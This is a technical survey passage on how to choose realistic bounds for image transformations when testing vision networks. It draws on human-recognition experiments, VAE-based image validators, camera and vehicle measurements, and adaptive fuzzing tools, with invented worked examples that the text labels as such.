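One way to choose a bound is to measure how strongly an image can be changed before people stop recognising what it shows. If people can still see a car through artificial frost, the label "car" still applies, and a network that misses the car has made a mistake.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, proposed writing safety requirements this way, but used a formula in place of human participants. They added increasing random noise to a street photograph until, at a variance of 0.067, the formula predicted that people would notice it. At a variance of only 0.001, the object detector YOLO v4 misclassified a sign as a traffic light. As with TensorFuzz's 0.4, the paper gives no scale for the pixel values, and 0.067 is not a believable limit of visibility on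 either a 0–1 or a 0–255 scale. On the first, noise of that variance typically shifts a pixel by 66 grey levels, which anyone would notice. On the second, the typical shift is a quarter of a level, and rounding would remove nearly all of the noise.

Requiring that a change be invisible is also much stricter than requiring that people still recognize the object. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) puts the smallest rotation that people notice at about 2.3° to 3.2°. A bound at that level would exclude nine of DeepTest's ten rotations, although people can still easily recognize a car tilted by 6°.

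### From human answers to a threshold

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, replaced the formula's result with answers from about 2,000 people. The team first chose eight transformations that could plausibly cause accidents, including frost, defocus blur and brightness changes, but not rotation.

They then applied each transformation at random strengths and measured the visual change in each picture. They used a formula that estimates how much visual information the altered picture has kept, and subtracted the result from 1, so 0 means no visible loss and 1 means that nothing is left. They chose this scale over the parameter value because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture.

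Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose "car" or "not car". Five people judged every picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. For each transformation, the team collected 5,000 answers on altered photographs from ImageNet. They sorted the answers by visual change, smoothed the resulting accuracy curve, and looked for the point where accuracy was significantly lower than on the originals. That point is the bound, and the network must do as well on altered pictures within it as on the originals.

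They repeated the experiment with four transformations on the much smaller CIFAR-10 photographs. These are the bounds they found:

| Transformation | ImageNet, correct answers | ImageNet, unchanged answers | CIFAR-10, correct answers | CIFAR-10, unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
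| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Shift of colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for brightness, 0.80 and 0.86.

Many of these bounds are very wide, partly because the task is easy. People can tell that a blurred shape is a car even when they can no longer name the model. Accuracy also understates the damage, because people who guess between two possible answers are right half the time. A fall of two percentage points therefore means that about 4% of the pictures have become unrecognisable.

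Hu and colleagues warn that their bounds apply only to the task and kind of image they tested. They found similar accuracy curves using random subsets of 60% of their ImageNet pictures. This check is lenient because they compared each subset with the full set, which contained it.

### Correct answers and unchanged answers

The table has two columns for each dataset, one for each requirement. The first requirement is that the network's accuracy should not fall. The second is that its answers should stay the same, whether or not they were right. The second requirement needs no labels, and DLFuzz and DeepHunter usually apply much the same rule to individual images.

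A network can meet one requirement and fail the other. For example, a network might classify 90 of 100 photographs correctly, and also 90 of their blurred copies. Its accuracy is unchanged, but if its ten errors are on different photographs each time, 20 of its answers have changed. A network that labels every image a car never changes its answers, but it is useless as a classifier.

People's answers can also change without lowering their average accuracy. On ImageNet, their answers began to change significantly at a contrast change of 0.28, but their accuracy did not fall until 0.77, presumably because some pictures became harder to read while others became easier. A test generator that relies on the seed's label should use the lower figure, since it reports failures on individual pictures. But on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell before the answers changed significantly, and the table of bounds gives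 no margins of error, so the gap between the two figures may be partly due to chance.

### What the test found in networks

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the requirements were almost impossible to meet. Under Gaussian noise, for example, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%. The rule adds a safety margin, here 1.0 percentage point, to this fall and requires the total to be zero or less. ResNet-50 would therefore have needed an accuracy of 100.5% on the noisy pictures.

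Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points on the six ImageNet networks and by 0.8 to 8.0 points on the seven CIFAR-10 networks. The larger falls reflect real weaknesses, at least on average, because people's accuracy did not drop significantly over the same parameter range.

Hu and colleagues also report that their method ranks networks differently from existing benchmarks, but some of the figures behind these rankings conflict. Under JPEG compression, the accuracy of a network called RLAT falls by 4.8 points, so at most 95.2% of its answers can have stayed the same, but the table lists 97.7% as unchanged.

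Their comparison with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs, is more useful for setting bounds. Some of the benchmark's brightness changes exceed the range that people tolerate, so it includes images that people may misidentify. Its five fixed levels also leave out many images that people can still recognize, because the noise, blur and frost don't reach the limits of human tolerance.

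### A worked calibration

Rotation needs a separate experiment because the visual-change formula does not work for transformations that move pixels. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limit in their larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. A tester can still use the rotation angle as the scale.

All the data in this example are invented. People read 1,000 digits at each of five angles, with one answer per digit, and the tester will tolerate a loss of two percentage points. If *p*₀ is the accuracy on upright digits, *p* the accuracy at some angle and *n* the number of answers at each angle, the standard error of the loss is

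$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Adding 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss gives a 95% upper limit, and subtracting them gives a 95% lower limit.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Loss (points) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.0% | | | |
| 15° | 97.6% | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| 30° | 96.8% | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 45° | 93.8% | 4.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| 60° | 85.0% | 13.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 |

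The loss passes two percentage points between 30° and 45°, and a straight line between those measurements puts the bound at 34°. Doing the same with the upper and lower limits of the loss gives 24° and 41°, a wide range of possible bounds. A cautious tester would use 24°. With 4,000 answers at each angle and the same percentages, the cautious bound would rise to 31°.

Hu and colleagues looked for the first significant fall in recognition instead of setting a tolerated loss. With the invented percentages and an ordinary 5% significance test, that fall would come at 45° with 250 answers per angle, at 30° with 1,000 and at 15° with 10,000. A small experiment would therefore justify a wide bound because it could not detect the damage. With a tolerated loss and an upper limit, the tester must collect more evidence to justify a wider bound.

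The shape of the accuracy curve also affects how much the bound depends on the tolerated loss. Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers from 7,718 people on altered images, covering 14 transformations and 16 classes. Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point. Changing the tolerated loss from two percentage points to three can move the bound a long way on the flat part of the curve, but barely moves it on the steep part.

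### Classes, seeds and viewing time

An average can hide a large drop in accuracy for one class. If nine of the ten digits lose no accuracy and the tenth loses 20 points, the average loss is two points, and the setting passes. Rotation is likely to cause this, because a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9, while a 0 stays recognizable at any angle. Setting a separate bound for each digit solves the problem but takes ten times as much testing if each bound is to be as precise as the shared one.

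Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found similar differences between everyday objects. People struggled mostly with views that hid an important part of the object, as when a corkscrew points straight at the viewer. A few objects, including a jellyfish and a parachute, were hard to recognise even when the picture was only rotated within its own plane.

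Seeds within a class differ as well. Hu's visual-change scale partly accounts for this, because a single limit on visual change becomes a different brightness range for each photograph, but it does not guarantee that every picture within the limit keeps its label. When *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* reused the CIFAR-10 answers, 80.7% of 1,574 altered pictures had the same majority label as their originals. A classifier that combined 13 measures and referred doubtful cases to a person identified these pictures more accurately than a single threshold on visual information. But its decisions reached 96% accuracy only when people labelled 49% of the pictures, and 99% only when they labelled 82%.

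A tester could instead find a bound for each seed. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) does this with vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It damages a picture in steps and keeps the first version the model no longer recognises. Repeating this with people would take many participants, because someone who has seen the clear version will recognise the damaged one more easily. If five people judge each of five levels and nobody sees more than one version of a picture, every seed needs 25 people.

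Viewing time can also decide whether a change passes. Ollikka and colleagues showed people objects turned to unusual angles in three dimensions and offered two possible names for each:

| Viewing time | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| No limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |

With a tolerated loss of two points, these rotations fail at both short viewing times but pass with unlimited viewing time. Hu's team chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fair, since most image classifiers process a picture in a single pass. Unlimited time makes more sense for deciding whether a label still applies. A picture that takes two seconds to recognise still shows the same object, so a bound based on brief glimpses will exclude some fair tests.

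### What a wrong human answer means

People may give a wrong answer because they cannot read the picture, for example under heavy noise, or because it now clearly shows something else, as when a 6 is turned upside down. Accuracy falls in both cases, so the tester needs to record which answers people gave.

Networks can now sometimes recognize images that people cannot, which makes it more important to distinguish transformations that obscure an image from those that change its correct label. In Shen's experiment, the three best networks were more accurate than people once Gaussian noise had raised the visual change above 0.85. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the best vision models matched or outperformed people on many distorted pictures, particularly those with covered areas or altered lighting. The point at which people fail is therefore a minimum standard for a network. A tester can add noise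 beyond that point, because the seed image gives the true label, but should count those failures separately. If a rotation has changed the meaning of a digit, the old label is wrong however good the network is.

### Combined transformations

Separate bounds for rotation and blur do not show how much of both can be applied to an image before people stop recognising it. A digit may be readable when it is rotated by 25° or blurred, but not when it is both. Hu's visual-change scale can measure the combined effect of pixel-value transformations, but it does not provide a limit for the combination. People tolerated a change of 0.98 from blur but only 0.48 from colour jitter, so a mixture of the two that measures 0.7 could be acceptable or far too strong.

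*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) points out that the order of transformations can also matter. Adding 100 to a pixel value of 60 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 240, while multiplying first gives 190.

The simplest way to set bounds for combined transformations is to show people the combinations that the tool will use. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* increases blur, noise, compression and shrinking together in fixed proportions, which reduces four settings to one scale. A bound on that scale applies only to that mixture. Shen's team found that people's accuracy fell in much the same way for four kinds of noise, and likewise for five kinds of blur, so one experiment may be enough for each family. Those experiments would still not cover noise and blur together.

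### Steering angles

Hu and colleagues (2020) separate outputs that should stay the same, such as a detector's class labels, from outputs that should move with the image, such as the boxes around detected objects. Their later definitions also allow measures other than accuracy, though they tested only classification.

Steering is harder because people looking at a still frame will not all choose the same angle, and they cannot tell how fast the car is going. A tester could ask several drivers to choose a steering angle for both the original frame and the altered one, and use their disagreement on the original as the baseline. Suppose their answers range from −2° to 3° on the original. If a slight tilt gives answers from −2° to 4°, the old angle is still reasonable. If a larger tilt gives −15° to 12°, the average may still be near zero, but the drivers no longer agree on what to do. The bound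 should exclude tilts that change either the typical angle or the spread much.

### Vision-language models as judges

Replacing people with a vision-language model would make all these experiments much cheaper, but early results were discouraging. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) compared model and human ratings of how well generated pictures matched their descriptions. The average ratings of two groups of people had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. The five models' ratings had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.56 with human ratings.

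The choice of model can greatly affect the bounds. On the rotated objects in Ollikka's experiment, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8% and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7%, close to the 98.9% that people reached without a time limit. A tester using Claude would have rejected rotations that a tester using Gemini accepted. Both models are now old, but newer comparisons also find uneven results. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Mehmood, Shah and colleagues tested six models on judgements of contrast, colourfulness and overall preference, and none consistently matched people on all three.

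A judge's answers can also depend on details that should be irrelevant. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked 13 models to label sentences and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture still changed about 20% of the labels. The effect was smaller, but still present, in the seven models that had passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators. A tester who validates a model as a judge therefore needs to keep using the same prompt and present the pictures in the same way.

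A model can answer correctly even when the object is no longer visible, for example by guessing that a street scene contains a car. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) blurred pictures until even the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, yet many answers stayed the same. On one set of yes-or-no questions about objects, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, but the answers that never changed were still 93.3% correct. A tester who treats an unchanged answer as proof that the object is still visible will set the bound too wide. Asking the same question with a blank picture would expose some of these guesses.

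When asked how well they would handle damaged pictures, models tend to make the opposite error and underestimate their accuracy. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026), 23 of 25 open models predicted that blur would reduce their accuracy more than it did, and 18 made the same mistake about covered areas. Measuring a model's answers is therefore better than relying on its predictions.

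*Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025) found that models allowed to decline to answer were almost always right about the corrupted pictures they did classify. The corruption strength at which a model starts to decline could serve as a provisional bound, but the tester would still have to check that people begin to struggle at about the same strength.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) offers a suitable standard for that check. It compares people and models at each level of distortion and treats the agreement between people as the upper limit for a model's agreement with them. In the rotation example, a tester could have people and a model read the same digits at all five angles. If the model's accuracy also falls by two points near 34° and it misreads mostly the same digits as people, the model could take over some of the later judging for similar digits and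 rotations.

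## Setting bounds from image data and operating conditions

Experiments with people show how far an image can change before they misread it, but not whether a camera will ever record such an image. To help judge that, a program can learn what real photographs usually look like and reject images that differ too much. Measurements of the vehicle and its camera can also help by showing how far the picture really tilts, shifts or darkens.

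### A cut-off from real images

The learned validators that auditors used to check DeepXplore and DLFuzz can also set a bound. Most of them rely on a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. A tester can turn it into a bound in four steps:

1. Train the VAE on real images from the task.
2. Let it rebuild other real images that were not in the training set. For each one, square the difference at every pixel and average the results to get the reconstruction error.
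3. Choose the share of real images that the bound may wrongly reject, and find the error that only this share exceeds.
4. Rebuild every generated image, and reject it if its error is above that cut-off.

For a 5% rejection rate and 1,000 held-out images, the tester sorts the reconstruction errors and takes the 950th smallest as the cut-off, which leaves 50 real images above it. A VAE usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a cut-off taken from training images would be too strict. The held-out images should come from many separate drives, because 1,000 consecutive frames at ten frames per second cover only 100 seconds of driving. Even with 1,000 unrelated images, the true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.6% to 6.4%.

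Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, fit a smooth curve to the errors instead of sorting them. Their tool, SelfOracle, uses a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers. For one set of driving images, the fitted curve has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. The cut-offs follow from the curve:

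| Real images rejected | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.056 |
| 1% | 0.065 |
| 0.1% | 0.076 |
| 0.01% | 0.086 |

A sample of 1,000 sorted errors is too small to give a cut-off for 0.01%. A fitted curve can give one, but the cut-off depends on the curve fitting well in a range where there are almost no images to check it.

Averaging over the whole frame also makes the score insensitive to changes that cover a small area. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a black patch covers 1% of the frame, on grey road with a value of 0.5. If the VAE redraws the road without the patch, the patch adds about 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, to the error. A typical image's error would rise from 0.038 to about 0.041, and the 5% cut-off would still accept the image, although the patch could hide a distant car. Brightening every pixel by 0.15 is harmless but can add as much as 0.0225, which would raise the same image's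 error to about 0.061 and cause the bound to reject it.

The rejection rate on real images doesn't determine what else the bound rejects. Stocco and Calzana tried several kinds of autoencoder, all with a 5% target. They drove simulated cars in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog and darkness, and recorded how often each version raised an alarm during a stretch of about three seconds:

| Autoencoder | Alarms in normal conditions | Alarms shortly before a crash or leaving the road |
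|---|---|---|
| Variational | 4.6% | 77% |
| Simple, one hidden layer | 5.2% | 72% |
| Deep, five layers | 4.5% | 56% |
| Convolutional | 2.2% | 4% |

The choice of model can therefore matter more than the choice of percentage. Some models even rate unfamiliar images as more probable than familiar ones. Dola and colleagues warn that a VAE trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles can do this with images of house numbers, so they avoided the animal and vehicle dataset.

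### Rare conditions

SelfOracle was designed to warn a moving car that it had entered unfamiliar conditions. With the VAE, it raised an alarm in 405 of the 526 stretches that came shortly before a crash or a departure from the road, but in only 11.9% of the other stretches driven in unusual conditions. The main objection to using it as a bound is that a tester who filtered test images with the same cut-off would discard many of the images that lead to crashes. DeepTest's filter has a similar fault, but it discards settings because the tested network does badly on them, whereas a VAE discards images because they are unfamiliar, and networks tend to fail on unfamiliar images.

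Part of the problem is the choice of training images. Riccio and Tonella trained their validators on the same images as the network under test, which is sensible for checking whether a test resembles what the network has learned. But if a car must drive in rain and its network was trained only on sunny images, a bound based on that training set will exclude the rain tests. Training the VAE on images from every condition the car will drive in would avoid this, if such images are available.

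A tester can also use the VAE to guide the search. Dola's team added the VAE's probability score to the quantity that DeepXplore maximises, so that each step moved towards both a failure and a more probable image. From 200 seeds on one digit network, this produced 29 failures that the VAE accepted, compared with 1 for ordinary DeepXplore. The number of accepted failures was 5.6 times that of ordinary DeepXplore across all the digit networks, and 1.6 times for house numbers. Because the same VAE guided the search and checked the results, these figures show that the search found images the VAE accepts, but not that the images kept their labels. This kind of guidance also favours common images over rare ones.

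*CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) is designed to generate rare images. The paper mentions a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot did not detect the white side of a lorry against a bright sky, an unusual combination of ordinary things. The method uses the VAE's compressed list of numbers, which training keeps close to a standard bell curve, so values near 0 are common and values near 3 or −3 are rare. The tester picks a band of probability, and the tool generates images only from that band.

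In the paper's two-number example, the band lies between the regions that hold 97% and 99% of the probability. If the numbers stood for stroke thickness and slant, one point in the band, (−0.3, 3.0), would be a digit of ordinary thickness with an extreme slant. The tool also divides each number's range into equally probable intervals and covers every combination of intervals for groups of two or three numbers. When generating rare images, it found 111 times as many faults as Sinvad.

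*Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) objects that CIT4DNN may miss a network's weaknesses because it looks for rare images instead. This criticism is fair if the goal is to find many failures quickly, but in a safety test it is also useful to learn that a network handles a rare condition correctly.

The more serious concern is that a VAE may generate poor images in rare regions, where it has few training examples. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* provides some indirect evidence from a different kind of generator. Pulling that generator's digits towards the average led people to accept more of them, but reduced a measure of visual diversity by 22%. Moving away from the average should therefore tend to produce more varied images, but also more invalid ones.

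Realistic images can also have the wrong label. *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, which presents Sinvad, reports that images from its VAE agree well with what people consider realistic. Yet in the independent audit, most of Sinvad's recognisable house numbers no longer showed the seed's digit. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues use a conditional VAE, which takes the intended label as an extra input. This should help keep the label fixed while other features change, but people would still have to check the results.

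A VAE cannot generate conditions that are missing from its training images, whatever its settings. If none of the photographs contain snow, the rarest region of the model will contain unusual scenes without snow.

### From measurements to image parameters

An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work, which can include types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. To derive bounds from it, a tester has to convert each condition into a change in the image. The following examples use invented measurements, but the conversions are ordinary camera geometry.

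**Roll.** Suppose a manufacturer allows a camera to be mounted up to 1° out of level, and test drives show that the car's body leans up to 3° in bends. When a camera rolls around the axis of its lens, the picture rotates by the same angle in the opposite direction, so the largest rotation is 1° + 3° = 4° either way. Of the ten rotations in DeepTest's published table, only the 3° one is within this bound. The lean has to be measured relative to the road, because on a banked road the car and the road tilt together and the lane still looks level.

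**Pitch.** When the car brakes, its nose dips and the scene moves up in the frame. The size of the shift depends on the focal length *f*, measured in pixels, which follows from the width of the frame *w* and the horizontal field of view *v*:

$$f = \frac{w/2}{\tan(v/2)} \qquad\qquad \text{shift} = f\tan\theta$$

For a frame 640 pixels wide and a field of view of 60°, *f* is 320/tan 30°, or 554 pixels. A dip of θ = 2° moves the centre of the picture by 554 × tan 2°, or about 19 pixels. The same formula applies to horizontal shifts, so on this camera DeepTest's largest shift of 100 pixels would correspond to a turn of about 10°. The formula is exact only at the centre. Towards the edges, the perspective also changes, which a uniform shift cannot reproduce.

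**Exposure.** One more stop of exposure doubles the light at every pixel, so a change in exposure resembles the contrast formula α*I* more than the addition of a constant β. Cameras also compress bright values before storing them, often roughly by raising them to the power 1/2.2. One extra stop then multiplies the stored values by 2^(1/2.2), or 1.37, and one stop less multiplies them by 0.73. If a camera's exposure can be wrong by one stop in either direction, α should range from about 0.73 to 1.37. DeepTest's largest contrast gain, 3.0, corresponds to about three and a half stops of overexposure.

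To set bounds for lens dirt, the tester can photograph a plain white surface through lenses from cars in service, then measure how much of the frame the dirt darkens and by how much. Dirt on a lens is too close to be in focus, so it usually makes soft, dim areas rather than sharp-edged black squares. It also stays in the same place from one frame to the next, which matters for networks that compare successive frames.

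The tester must also decide what share of real operating conditions each range should cover. A range that covers 99.9% of driving time leaves out 3.6 seconds per hour on average, and those seconds may include the pothole or emergency braking that matters most. The tester can widen the range to include such events, but should report how often they occur.

Stocco and Calzana simulated weather using ranges that lack this link to the world. They varied rain from 100 to 10,000 simulated drops per second, fog from 100 to 2,000 particles and snow from 100 to 800. Another team could use these numbers to repeat the experiment in the same simulator, but comparing them with weather records would require a further measurement, such as how many millimetres of simulated rain fall in an hour or how far a driver can see in the simulated fog.

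### Two steering angles for one picture

A measured range shows only that a change can happen, not what the correct action is when it does. Suppose a loose bolt lets the camera turn 2° to the right. The road ahead moves about 19 pixels to the left, but the car is still pointing down its lane, so the correct action is to hold the wheel steady. If the car itself turns 2° to the right, the distant road moves by the same amount, but the correct action is to steer left.

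The two pictures can be almost identical, especially if no part of the car is visible. A bound of 2° is realistic in both cases, but the seed's steering angle stays correct only in the first. The tester therefore has to record the cause of a shift as well as its size. If the cause is a loose camera, a network that steers left has made a mistake, but it may not be able to avoid that mistake from a single picture. The remedy might be a program that detects a misaligned camera rather than a better steering network.

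Other physical changes can alter the correct action. Heavy rain may call for a lower speed, and Stocco and Calzana point out that the correct steering angle for the same bend can depend on speed. They also argue that it is hard to say how large an error in a single steering angle must be to count as a failure.

They judge the whole drive instead of each frame. Their simulator automatically detects when the car hits something or leaves the road, and counts either as a failure. A tester could apply a 4° rotation to every frame of a simulated drive and count a failure only if the car leaves its lane. Each frame then no longer needs to keep its old steering angle, but the result depends on how well the simulator imitates real roads, cameras and cars.

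### What adaptive methods adapt to

Several recent tools adjust the size of their changes automatically. The batch fuzzer by Zhang and Sui only scales its steps to the pixel limits in its specification, so it doesn't find the right bound.

Suppose one pixel may vary by 0.2 and another by 0.01, and the tester sets the step to 10% of the range. The tool's per-pixel version moves the first pixel by up to 0.02 and the second by up to 0.001. Its simpler version averages the two ranges and uses a step of 0.0105 for both. That step is larger than the second pixel's whole range, while the first pixel would need 19 steps to cross its range. The published algorithm also enlarges the steps for seeds it picks repeatedly, from 10% of the range to 19% on the second pick and 27% on the third.

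All of this makes the search more efficient, but the tool doesn't check what the image shows. It counts a violation whenever the network's output differs from the seed's label, whether or not that label still applies.

Even the gain in efficiency comes mostly from another feature, which is that the tool processes many images at once:

| Images | One at a time, fixed step | Batch, one shared step | Batch, per-pixel steps |
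|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19,229 | 73,316 | 75,208 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 14,562 | 60,242 | 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 16,890 | 23,125 | 25,274 |

Per-pixel steps increased the number of violations by 2% to 9%, and helped more when the steps were very small. On TinyImageNet, they yielded 38% more violations than a shared step when the step size was 5% of the range, but 16% fewer when it was 30%.

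*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* also describes an adaptive version, which comes closer to adjusting a bound. It pulls a generated image towards the average only as far as necessary for the image to pass a set of automatic checks. The checks include whether the tested classifier gives the intended label with enough confidence, so the bound depends partly on the network under test, as in DeepTest. For digits, the adaptive version needed 161 starting points to produce 25 tests, compared with 504 without the pull towards the average. People accepted 15 of the 25 tests, compared with 20 at the best fixed setting.

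*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (Ur Rehman and Izurieta, 2025) uses statistics to look for programming errors in the code that trains a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Training starts from random numbers, so two networks trained by the same correct code can disagree about an image. A tester who simply compared results before and after a transformation would mistake this random difference for a bug.

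They therefore train 30 networks on the original X-rays and another 30 on transformed ones, then compare how the two groups classify each test image. In their example, 25 of the first 30 networks classify the image as pneumonia, and 23 of the second 30 do. That difference could easily be due to chance. In an ordinary chi-square test at the 5% level, the second number would have to fall to 18 for the difference to be significant.

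The seven transformations have fixed settings, which the statistics do not adjust. They include a slight blur, a rotation by 180°, a small rectangle outside the chest, and between 300 and 1,000 single-pixel dots that imitate dust or a faulty machine. Before the experiments, ur Rehman and Izurieta checked that the transformations did not greatly reduce the original model's performance. This check again uses the tested system to justify the bound. The method found six of the seven bugs they had planted in each of two programs.

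The significance test limits false alarms caused by randomness in training, but only for one comparison at a time. The test set has 624 X-rays. If the code were correct and each X-ray had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 31 would show a significant difference. A tester would need to correct for this before treating a single significant result as evidence of a bug.

### Requirements and guarantees

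| Approach | What it needs | What it can guarantee | What still needs a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off from a VAE | real images from every intended condition, some held out | it wrongly rejects about the chosen share of similar real images | labels, and whether it accepts bad images |
| Generating rare images | a good generative model of those conditions | the tests cover the chosen region of the model | whether people can recognise the images, and their labels |
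| Field measurement | records from real vehicles and cameras, and a conversion for each parameter | the range covers a stated share of the recorded conditions | labels, and combinations of changes |
| Judging simulated drives | a simulator and a definition of failure | the car did or did not fail in the simulation | whether the simulation matches the road |
| Adaptive batch fuzzing | limits that somebody has already chosen | every tested image is within those limits | whether the limits preserve labels |
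| Statistical metamorphic testing | code that the tester can run dozens of times | a known false-alarm rate for each comparison, if the test's assumptions hold | whether the transformations are fair |

Some of these approaches work well together. For example, a tester could measure how far exposure varies across a fleet of cars, calculate the range of values this allows for each pixel, and give those limits to a batch fuzzer. But per-pixel limits would also let the fuzzer brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, which no change of exposure can do. Searching over the exposure setting itself would keep every image within the measured range.
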